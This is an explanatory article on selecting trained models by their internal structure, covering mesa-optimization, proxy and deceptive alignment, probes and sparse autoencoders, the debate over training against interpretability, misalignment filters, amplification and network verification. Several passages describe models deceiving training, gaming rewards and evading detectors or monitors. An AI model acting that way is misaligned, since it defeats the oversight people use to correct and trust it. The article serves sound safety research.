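# Selecting learned algorithms by their internal structure, and the limits of transparency tools

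## What it means to select a model by its internals

Internals-based selection is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence systems in which developers keep, reject or reshape a model based partly on how it produces its outputs and partly on how good those outputs are. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the proposal in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were concerned with one failure, in which a model scores well throughout training while pursuing something other than what the training rewards. They also thought the methods the proposal needs were out of reach.

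Developers train a neural network rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose a score, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step to raise the score on the training data. This procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, is the base optimizer. The learned algorithm is what the trained network does with an input.

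Some learned algorithms may themselves be optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it was one. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek prefix that they use as the opposite of "meta", and they call its criterion for choosing plans its mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

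Two lines of mathematics in the paper connect the two objectives:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \text{ where}$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) and 𝔼 for an expected value. The upper line describes training, in which the base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The lower line describes the network with parameters θ, which follows the policy that does best on its own objective, the mesa-objective, assuming for simplicity that its search is perfect. The mesa-objective appears only in the lower line, so it can affect the choice of parameters only through the policy. If two sets of parameters contain different mesa-objectives but yield the same policy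 on the training data, they score equally on the base objective, and the upper line gives no reason to prefer either.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger said that inductive biases determine which of the models that perform equally well in training is actually produced. Inductive biases are a training procedure's tendencies to arrive at some kinds of function, such as simple ones, sooner than others. Ordinary training therefore favours some internal structures over others, but nobody chose these tendencies for that purpose, and researchers understood them poorly.

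### Proxy alignment

A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective both in training and in new kinds of situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but may diverge elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red objects. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that aims for red objects would navigate competently to the furniture instead of the doors.

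In proxy alignment, the most common concern in this literature, the mesa-objective is a quantity that correlated with the base objective in training. The paper gives two cleaning robots as examples. One maximises the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it has the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The other maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, but in a house with potted plants, the soil is a richer source.

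Causation runs in opposite directions in these two cases. The sweeping robot cleans the floor as a result of pursuing its proxy, whereas the vacuuming robot cleans the floor as a means to its proxy. In the general case, which covers both, some third quantity raises both the proxy and the base objective in the training environment. The network pursues that quantity to raise the proxy, and the base score rises as a by-product.

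A model can also be pseudo-aligned because of its own false beliefs. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff that exists, and which falsely believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. A selector that could read the robot's objective would detect the misalignment, but one that checked only for harmful plans would pass the robot, because it has none at the time of the check.

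One reason the paper gives for expecting proxies is that a good proxy saves computation. A person who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out, before avoiding a stubbed toe, that the injury slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Another reason is that many objectives fit any given set of training data, but only a few of them agree with the base objective everywhere else. This counting argument shows that a high training score is weak evidence about which objective a network has. It does not by itself show how often training ends at a proxy, because gradient descent does not draw objectives at random.

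### The button and the lamp

The red-door problem comes from the training data, because nothing in the mazes distinguishes a door from a red thing. Adding a few blue doors would fix it. Hubinger and colleagues describe another example in which the data do contain the answer, but training still cannot use it.

Suppose an agent can press a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds after each press, and nothing else can light the lamp. The base objective rewards only light. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can, so they will collect the same total reward.

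A person with a log of the rewards could work out what the reward is for. If an agent presses the button at second 0, a reward for pressing would arrive at second 0. The reward arrives at second 10, so it must be for the lamp. The base optimizer ranks agents by the total reward their policies collect and does not infer their objectives. The two agents' totals are equal, and longer training in the same room would not break the tie. The agents would act differently in a room where someone had disconnected the button or fitted a wall switch to the lamp.

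Testers could build that other room. Adversarial training does this by looking for situations where a model would go wrong and training on them, but somebody must be able to produce those situations. Hubinger's 2019 follow-up post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, repeats an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factorise. Testers cannot produce that input because they cannot find the factors, although the model could easily check them.

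The lamp example also suggests looking inside the agents. They act alike, but one agent's search ranks plans by expected presses and the other's ranks them by expected light. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a closely related problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* In that problem, a model predicts that an action will lead to reassuring sensor readings, which may be because all will be well or because someone will have tampered with the sensors to fake the readings. The predicted readings look the same in both cases, but the mechanisms behind the predictions differ, and ARC has looked for training strategies that use the difference.

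### The proposal of 2019 and its obstacles

Hubinger and colleagues devote only a few sentences to internals-based selection. They start by noting that developers already do some of it. Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Two networks can give identical outputs with weights of different sizes, so the penalty selects on something other than behaviour. But it is very coarse, because the size of the weights does not directly measure whether a network's search is directed at buttons or at lamps. Whether and how such penalties affect a network's objective is a separate empirical question.

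They then suggest replacing weight size with "a more sophisticated function of a learned algorithm's internal workings". They compare this to building the search procedure by hand and training only the part that predicts reward. Then a model that expected the reward at the moment of the button press would be wrong by ten seconds, and training would correct it even though its behaviour was perfect. But training corrects predictions only on the training data, so it doesn't determine what reward the model would predict in new situations.

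One way to select a model by its internals would be to train a meta-learner, a system that learns how to train other systems, specifically to prevent pseudo-alignment. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes this as beyond the techniques of the day, though similar in principle to meta-learners that others had built for robustness. In the extreme version, the base optimizer would reason about the learned algorithm, or prove things about it, before selecting it. Methods for proving properties of networks existed in 2019. They mostly covered relations between inputs and outputs, but at least one could in principle handle statements about a network's internal values. However, as the paper notes in its survey of related work, nobody had a formal specification of optimization, so there was no precise statement to prove.

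The authors considered the weakness of transparency tools the main obstacle. These tools are methods for using a network's weights or internal values to find out what it computes. A selector can penalise only what it can measure, and partial measurement may mislead. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Hubinger an example. A maze-solving program has one variable labelled as its utility, which holds the length of the path, and another labelled as its maximiser, to which a careless programmer has assigned a function that minimises. The program finds the shortest path, but an auditor whose tools showed only the variable names, not the code, would conclude that it looks for the longest. Hubinger agreed that such tools could lead people badly astray, because a trained network need not be built in a way that is easy to read.

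Hubinger and colleagues also worried that the selector might have to be better at searching for problems than the mesa-optimizer is at hiding them. How much this matters depends on the kind of misalignment. The vacuuming robot isn't hiding anything from an inspector, although its workings may still be hard to understand. The concern fully applies to what the paper calls deceptive alignment. Suppose that a model's objective extends beyond the next parameter update, that the model represents the fact that training will alter it if it scores badly, and that it expects this threat to end at some point. Its best strategy is then to score well until the threat ends, whatever its objective is. Hubinger argues in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that an overseer would have to know more about such a model than the model knows about itself.

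The last obstacle is a regress. A selector this capable may itself need to be trained by a third optimizer, which would make it a learned algorithm that may also be pseudo-aligned. It might approve the right models in training and the wrong ones later. A footnote in the paper mentions iterated distillation and amplification as a possible way out. In the simplest form of amplification, a person who can consult the current model answers the questions that supervise its further training. Hubinger's follow-up post suggests that developers could have an earlier version of the model, one they trust, oversee later versions. If they find a problem, they search the saved versions for the point where it entered and retrain from just before it. The scheme then only has to ensure that no model on the path training actually takes becomes able to deceive its overseer between two inspections. This eases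 the regress but not the first obstacle. Hubinger writes that the approach has little chance of working without adequate transparency tools.

### Penalising and rejecting

The paper gives no formula for internals-based selection, but one extra term in the upper line of its mathematics expresses the most direct form:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big) - \lambda\, C(\theta)\,\Big]$$

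C(θ) is a number that measures some unwanted property of the network's internals, and λ sets how much base score the developers will give up to reduce C(θ) by one unit. The formula describes ordinary training when λ is zero, and a standard kind of weight regularisation when C is the sum of the squared weights. A penalty counts as internals-based only if it can differ between two networks that have the same policy. Even an elaborate penalty on rude answers fails this test, because networks that give the same answers receive the same penalty.

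To illustrate the term with invented numbers, suppose the button and lamp agents both have a base score of 100, and a perfect tool gives C = 1 for the button agent and C = 0 for the lamp agent. Any positive λ then breaks the tie in favour of the lamp agent. If the proxy saves the button agent enough computation to raise its base score to 102, training will select the button agent unless λ is greater than 2. If the tool also has the two agents the wrong way round, a larger λ widens the button agent's lead.

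In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reports Olah's case for this kind of feedback. Olah, a leading transparency researcher, thinks good tools would let developers reward or penalise how a model reached its output as well as the output itself.

Developers can also leave the training objective alone and apply the test to finished models. They train a network, compute C, keep the network if C falls below a threshold, and otherwise discard it and train another. Hubinger describes one such scheme in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), in which developers train an agent in an environment that encourages cooperation and honesty, and people then use transparency tools, among other methods, to check the resulting model for deception.

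The two uses of C affect the network differently. A penalty changes the parameters at every step of training, so the base optimizer searches for parameters that make C low, whatever the reason. When developers use C only to accept or reject a model, training has fixed the parameters before anyone computes C. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that a flawed test can be useless as a penalty and still, as a filter, improve the odds of getting an aligned model. Some of Hubinger's own plans fall between these two uses. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he argues for tools that show what models are doing during training, so that developers can see how a change in the training alters the internal structure.

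### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

In practice, researchers have to compute C from either the network's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. A penalty on activations is therefore usually an average over the inputs that researchers have run, and a mechanism that is active only on other inputs may add nothing to it.

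A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as deception, from a network's activations. They collect activations from cases with and without the property and fit a rule that separates the two. Often the rule computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve directly as the penalty. Probes take little compute to run, but they need labelled examples of the property. A probe that separates the examples well shows that the activations carry information correlated with the labels, but the network may not use that information.

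A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \quad \text{with most of the } f_i \text{ equal to zero}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction on the given input. Researchers look at the inputs on which a direction is strong and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "flattery". They don't need examples of the unwanted property beforehand, so an auditor may find something that nobody thought to look for. However, the sum only approximates the activations, and the labels are people's interpretations. Like a variable name in Filan's maze program, a label may or may not describe the actual computation.

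### Evidence from models that may not search at all

Neither tool identifies a mesa-objective, and it is unclear how many networks have one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described their work as "still only speculative". Two years later, on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time were not mesa-optimizers. He thought OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at about a professional level, was more likely a collection of heuristics that training had selected for winning, even though it looked as if it was trying to win. He added that nobody could look inside such models well enough to check.

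Most of the evidence since then comes from a setup that is easier to produce, in which researchers take a network with a hidden or unwanted behaviour, often one they planted themselves, and test whether a tool can find the behaviour or a penalty can remove it. Hubinger later worked on such a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, and discussed it in AXRP's episode *39* (2024). The programme builds "model organisms", models designed to show some type of misalignment, so that researchers can study how it arises and whether they can remove it. The episode also covered whether the models in the programme's best-known paper, "Sleeper Agents", are proper models of deceptive alignment.

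These experiments bear most directly on the weakness of transparency tools, because a tool has to read a network's internals whether or not the network is running a search. A tool's failures generalise to mesa-optimizers better than its successes do. If a tool misses a planted behaviour in a network that does nothing to conceal it, there is little reason to expect it to find an objective that a mesa-optimizer is concealing. If the tool succeeds, the researchers may have had advantages that a developer would lack, such as labelled examples and a good idea of what to look for, and the behaviour may have been a fixed response to a trigger with no objective behind it. Unless something in the set-up pushes the model towards concealment, these experiments do not test whether a selector can search better than a model can hide.

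The selection formula does not refer to search, and C can penalise any internal property that a tool can measure. Internals-based selection could therefore prove useful against backdoors or lies in networks that are bundles of heuristics. That would still leave open whether it can distinguish the agent that maximises button presses from the one that maximises light.

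## Arguments about testing a model's internals and training on the test

MacDermott (2025) argues for using an imperfect test to reject finished models rather than as a penalty in training. The argument rests on a simple example, which the survey *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) repeats. In the example, developers have a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of the resulting models are aligned. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. They pick an idea at random, train a model with it, and discard the model if it fails the test, repeating this until a model passes.

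Out of 100 such models, 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would be misaligned, and 9 of those would pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 1$$

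The fraction 0.10/0.90 expresses the base rate, the share of aligned models before testing. The fraction 0.90/0.10 is the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Only 18% of all models pass, so the developers need about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes.

If a second test of the same quality makes mistakes that are independent of the first test's, it raises the chance from 50% to 90% and the average number of runs to about 11. If both tests make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Most real pairs of tests would probably fall in between, so developers need to know how often the second test catches a misaligned model that has passed the first.

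MacDermott also gives a bad case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. For that case, the table uses pass rates of 90% for aligned models and 45% for misaligned ones.

| Filter | Aligned models passing, per 1,000 trained | Misaligned models passing, per 1,000 trained | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs needed |
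|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two tests with identical mistakes | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two tests, where half the misaligned models that fool one also fool the other | 81 | 45 | 64% | 7.9 |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Bad case, one test | 9 | about 446 | 2% | 2.2 |

### The same test as a penalty

Now suppose the developers put the test into the loss. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is very close, in the space of possible weights, to another misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent moves through that space in small steps. Moving to the nearby model removes the penalty just as well as becoming aligned would, and it takes a much smaller change in the weights. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott presents this as a likely outcome,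 since nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path of training, whereas the 50% for the filter follows mathematically from the set-up.

We can calculate how wrong this guess would have to be for the penalty to do as well as the filter. In the example, 81% of models are misaligned and would fail the test. Let r be the share of these that the penalty turns into aligned models, and suppose the rest become misaligned models that pass. The chance of getting an aligned model is then 0.10 + 0.81r, which matches the filter's 50% when r is about 0.49. The penalty would therefore have to align about half of the models that would otherwise fail, although it would need one training run instead of 5.6. In the bad case, it would only have to align about 2% of them, because the filter helps so little there. The argument doesn't determine r, so it has to be measured by experiment.

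MacDermott compares the filter to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and stops strangers in the street until one can translate a sentence. Another donor advertises the offer and the sentence on a poster, and will probably pay someone who has looked up the translation.

### Assumptions behind the filter

The calculation treats each model as an independent draw. But successive runs at one company may share most of their data, methods and staff, so whatever made one model misaligned is likely to affect the next. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, and a model that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. Developers who keep training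 models until one passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, as often as they would with no test. They would do better to treat the early failures as evidence that their ideas don't work.

The test also has to stay as accurate as it was at the start. Its pass rates apply to models made from the original list of ideas, but developers who see a failure will usually change something in response, so the results influence later training. MacDermott accepts this and notes that ordinary machine learning uses validation data in the same way. Overfitting to that data happens, but in practice it is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training data.

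The pressure is greater when developers keep training the same model after removing whatever the test found. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares this to natural selection. Interpretability tools catch some bad behaviours, training for capability creates new ones, and over many rounds the behaviours that survive are the ones the tools miss.

A developer may also be unable to afford enough training runs to get a model that passes. With three runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes the single test, and a 75% chance that none passes two independent tests. If none passes, the developer has to give up or release a model that failed. Testing early in training would make it cheaper to reject a model, but a model that passes halfway through may still become misaligned later.

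Finally, the calculation assumes that models do not anticipate the test. Hubinger and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that moves around a small grid. The agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It runs five times, and the base optimizer can change its objective only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can reach B on the remaining three. A behavioural test before release would give such an agent another reason to go to A.

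A test of internals might still find that the agent's search ranks plans by B. But a capable model that expects an inspection may be able to influence its activations on inputs that look like a test, even if no one has told it about the test. Filtering models this way doesn't train them to hide misalignment, but it favours misaligned models that already can. If half of all misaligned models passed instead of 10%, a passing model's chance of being aligned would fall from 50% to about 17%.

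### Whether a test can stay out of training

MacDermott's critics reply that no test is completely separate from training. Training data may describe the test, or the reward may favour models that do well on something similar. Training then optimises for the test to some extent, even if nobody has added the test to the loss.

Bayes' rule holds however developers train, but training can change both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. Suppose developers train on the test early, while the model is too weak to fool it, and this raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. Even if the test is useless afterwards, one run gives them a 60% chance of an aligned model, while using the test only as a filter gives them a 50% chance and takes 5.6 runs on average. These numbers are invented, and early training might instead make models better at concealing misalignment. The example shows only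 that making a test less informative isn't always a net loss.

Even if the stipulation about nearby models holds, a small penalty may not move misaligned models that fail the test if the ordinary training loss strongly favours them over those that pass. The penalty's effect early in training, before a model's objectives have settled, may matter more than which models are close together at the end.

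*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some of the available tests in training and saving the others for evaluation. This works best when the two groups of tests fail in different ways, for the same reason that a second independent test improves the filter.

### The "most forbidden technique"

Many people in AI safety go further than MacDermott and oppose any training on interpretability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces both more aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote, as quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026). In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden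 technique". He describes a model that produces an output X by a method M, which developers study using a technique T. He argues that developers should train only on X, because they need T to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on T's results will teach the model to defeat it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on the practice in February 2026. He argued that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to accept proxies based on outputs but reject those based on internals. He added that using internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. He wanted researchers to find out when the method works, and did not claim that companies should already use it on their most advanced models.

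The argument that all training uses proxies can also support the opposite conclusion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training against bad outputs, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that outputs and internals differ in what developers can still check after training on them. Developers who train on outputs can still check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. If they train on the chain of thought, they can still check the internals. But if they train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, the model may only have become harder to read, and they have nothing else to check. Nanda answered that internals can be read in many ways, so if training defeats linear probes, non-linear probes or probes for other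 concepts might still work.

Both answers could be right, depending on how far the damage from training spreads between tools. Schoen also worried that companies would adopt the technique as soon as it seemed useful and leave others to prove that it caused concealment. Nanda thought such research would be easy, but that critics would also need to show that the damaged tools had been important.

Nanda distinguishes between frozen probes, which stay the same throughout training, and retrained ones. The network may learn to represent deception in a way that a frozen probe misses, but developers can train a new probe on the finished network and will probably find the representation again. If they instead retrain the probe every hundred steps, it keeps adapting as the representation changes, so training may push the network towards representations that no simple probe can read. Nanda expects retraining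 to make the penalty more effective, but he also worries about it more because it might break many other tools.

Nanda also argues that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. Suppose a model loses 1 unit of score if it does a task properly, a penalty of λ units if it cheats openly, and 3 units if it cheats in a way the detector misses, which is harder. If λ is above 1, honest work scores best. But if the task is so difficult that honest work loses 5 units, hidden cheating scores best whenever λ is above 3. On this view, a detector can be useful even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent may not find the best option, since it only follows small improvements from wherever it starts.

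### Different ways to connect the signal

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that the damage from training on interpretability depends on how the signal reaches the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts as cheating and developers lower the reward for those 16, training will reinforce the other 16, nearly all of which are honest because the probe rarely misses cheating.

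Alternatively, developers could add the probe's reading to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. The gradient then specifies how to change the activations to lower the reading. Because the probe reads a single direction in the activations, training can lower the reading by rotating the activations slightly, which is much faster than dismantling the circuits responsible for cheating.

The argument for using the reward depends on evasion starting out rare. Training reinforces an undetected cheat just as it reinforces an honest attempt. If cheating also earns a higher score on the task, undetected cheats could gradually become more common. The post concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

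Byrnes thinks that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability one day becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. But he argues that the human brain already contains a version of the practice that avoids the obvious problem. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in the person's learned model of the world.

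In Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and it updates beliefs using prediction errors and desires using rewards. The reward depends on a person's beliefs but doesn't directly change them, so it creates no direct pressure to hide them. An AI system built this way could have a probe that reads its beliefs and a reward that changes only its desires.

Byrnes later added a correction. The system may already have two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. The reward doesn't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more likely next time. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the system's beliefs. He also warns that indirect effects can undermine the design, as they do human social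 instincts.

Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. A commenter on his post suggested creating one with gradient routing, a method that controls which parameters a training signal can change. The commenter acknowledged that a network may not have separate parameters for desires, and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has used a simpler kind of separation, running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can't lower the probe's reading by rearranging its own activations, because the probe reads only the copy's. It can lower the reading only by changing the text that the copy processes. Two networks that produce the same text would therefore receive the same penalty, so this is not internals-based selection in the strict sense. *The Future of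 Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks this design as safer than putting the model's own probe reading into the reward, and less safe than Byrnes's.

Goodfire also has a broader plan to use interpretability before the model learns anything unwanted. Its *Intentional design* describes tools that predict what the model would learn from a given piece of data, so that developers can change what it learns. A commenter in the discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* suggests that a general theory could explain which ways of connecting interpretability to training are good and which are harmful, but says the theory still has to be developed.

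Some proposals would let developers use what a tool finds without rewarding the model for changing the tool's reading. One commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests tracking a measure of cheating throughout training. If it rises, developers would stop, fix the tasks that allowed the model to cheat, and restart from a point before the cheating began. A model that cheats undetectably could still appear by chance, but training would not have favoured it for evading the measure. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow training on interpretability only if evaluators tested the version from before that training and the company made that version as widely available as the new one.

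### The third optimizer

Most of these arguments take the detector for granted and don't address the regress that arises if the selector also needs training, since it could then be misaligned too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about the helper networks that many safety schemes use to train or check a main model. It argues that these helpers are likely to have weaknesses the main model could exploit.

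The article gives subjective risk ratings for several schemes. It rates training on a learned model of human preferences as high risk, because the main model has a strong incentive to exploit its helper. It rates auditing tools such as transparency methods as low-to-medium risk. It rates iterated amplification, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested as a possible answer to the regress, as medium risk. In that scheme, according to the article, the main model is highly able to exploit its helper but has little incentive to.

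Iterated amplification starts with a weak model that people trust. A person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the model. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and repeat the process with the new model. A person working with many copies of the previous model could inspect each new model, so nobody would have to build a much stronger selector from scratch.

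For this to solve the regress, people must be able to divide a question such as "does this network have a hidden objective?" into parts that the copies can answer. Training a model to imitate answers must also not give it a new objective. This is the original problem again, because such training selects the model by its outputs. Even if each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 50 rounds would be about 61%. And more copies using the same transparency tools won't find a hidden objective that those tools can't detect.

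Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* tries to narrow the inspector's task to checking for "acceptable" behaviour, an idea from Paul Christiano. Acceptability should be defined so that people would be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and so that requiring it doesn't make training much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

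Acceptable behaviour in training gives only limited reassurance about deployment. Starting from a uniform prior over how often the model behaves acceptably, the post calculates that after n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in m steps of deployment is m/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable steps, the chance is about 0.1% for the next thousand and about 50% for the next million. Even this calculation assumes that deployment looks the same as training, and a deceptive model would try to detect any difference.

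The training scheme therefore adds an adversary that describes dangerous situations without having to produce them. Its description could be "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can supply the factors. The model's penalty is

$$L_M = P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(U(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\, x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

where α is the description, x is an input drawn from deployment, and U means that the model M behaves unacceptably on it. If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the model would then have a 90% chance of behaving unacceptably, the penalty is 0.009. An amplified version of M finds the description and estimates both probabilities.

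Hubinger distinguishes two problems with this arrangement. The amplified model might behave unacceptably because M does, and even if it behaves well, it might be unable to correct M. He addresses the recursion by having a trusted earlier version oversee the later ones. He wants the overseer to fail M unless M is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is acceptable. The overseer then doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad, but a good model also fails if the overseer can't understand it. Hubinger considers this the hardest condition to meet, because it requires a capable model that is both acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm it, and training must be able to find that model without much extra difficulty.

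He suggests making models more transparent by inspecting them after training, choosing a more readable architecture, or rewarding transparency during training. Rewarding transparency raises the dispute about training on interpretability again, and so does the penalty itself. When a reader objected that the penalty could train a model to conceal bad behaviour, Hubinger replied that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he expected gradient descent to overfit to the signal without the model deliberately trying to trick the overseer, and he thought the overfitting was solvable. In MacDermott's example, training gets around the test without any model intending to deceive, so overfitting alone could be enough to defeat the scheme.

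Hubinger also considers using a separate adversary, which would need its own guarantee of acceptability. He suggests making its task so narrow that it could not learn complex deceptive behaviour from its data. For example, developers could train it only to prove that a model behaves unacceptably under certain assumptions. A simple program that needs no training can check a formal proof, so developers would not have to trust the network that found it.

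## Proofs about trained networks, and proofs that hidden behaviour can escape inspection

A proof about a trained network needs a property, a set of inputs, and a bound that holds for the whole set. For example, the property might be that a steering network never turns the wheel by more than ten degrees, and the set might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel. The bound is a number, computed from the weights, that the steering angle cannot exceed on any of those images. A proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tested and any that contain the factors of RSA-2048, which no tester can produce.

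Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the base optimizer might prove things about a learned algorithm before selecting it, and they counted this as selection on internals. This can be selection on internals even if the property being proved concerns only behaviour, because a verifier works from the weights. It may find a proof for only one of two networks that compute the same function, even though both have the property.

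### Local robustness

Most formal verification of neural networks concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change how the network classifies it. For an image x of class c and a permitted change ε, the claim to prove is

$$f_c(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for all } j \neq c \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where the network gives class j the score f_j, and i runs over the pixels.

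Verifiers usually start by calculating upper and lower bounds on each internal value, layer by layer. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term is at most 1, so bounding the terms separately gives an upper bound of 2 on their sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, a verifier can consider negative and non-negative inputs separately. One term is zero in each case, so the upper bound falls to 1. Larger networks may need splits on many ReLUs, and splitting on k of them produces up to 2^k cases.

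No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Its designer turned instances of 3-SAT into questions about networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. In each test problem, some input drives the network's two outputs into a forbidden range exactly when some assignment satisfies the conditions. A tool that could quickly verify every network with a single hidden layer would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. For 100 variables and 500 conditions, that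 layer needs only 700 units.

Verifiers do solve many problems outside the hardest cases. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The largest network entered was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so its inclusion doesn't mean that tools can reliably prove properties of networks that size. Another group of problems uses image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in large language models. The designers made these transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

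A proof can also cover only a tiny set of inputs. In one group of problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof wouldn't show whether the maze agent from the 2019 paper is looking for doors or for red things, because an image of a red door still shows a red door after so small a change.

Another group of problems confirms that provability depends on a network's internal structure. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one for which the same property is harder to prove. A developer who kept only networks with proofs would therefore reject some that behave well.

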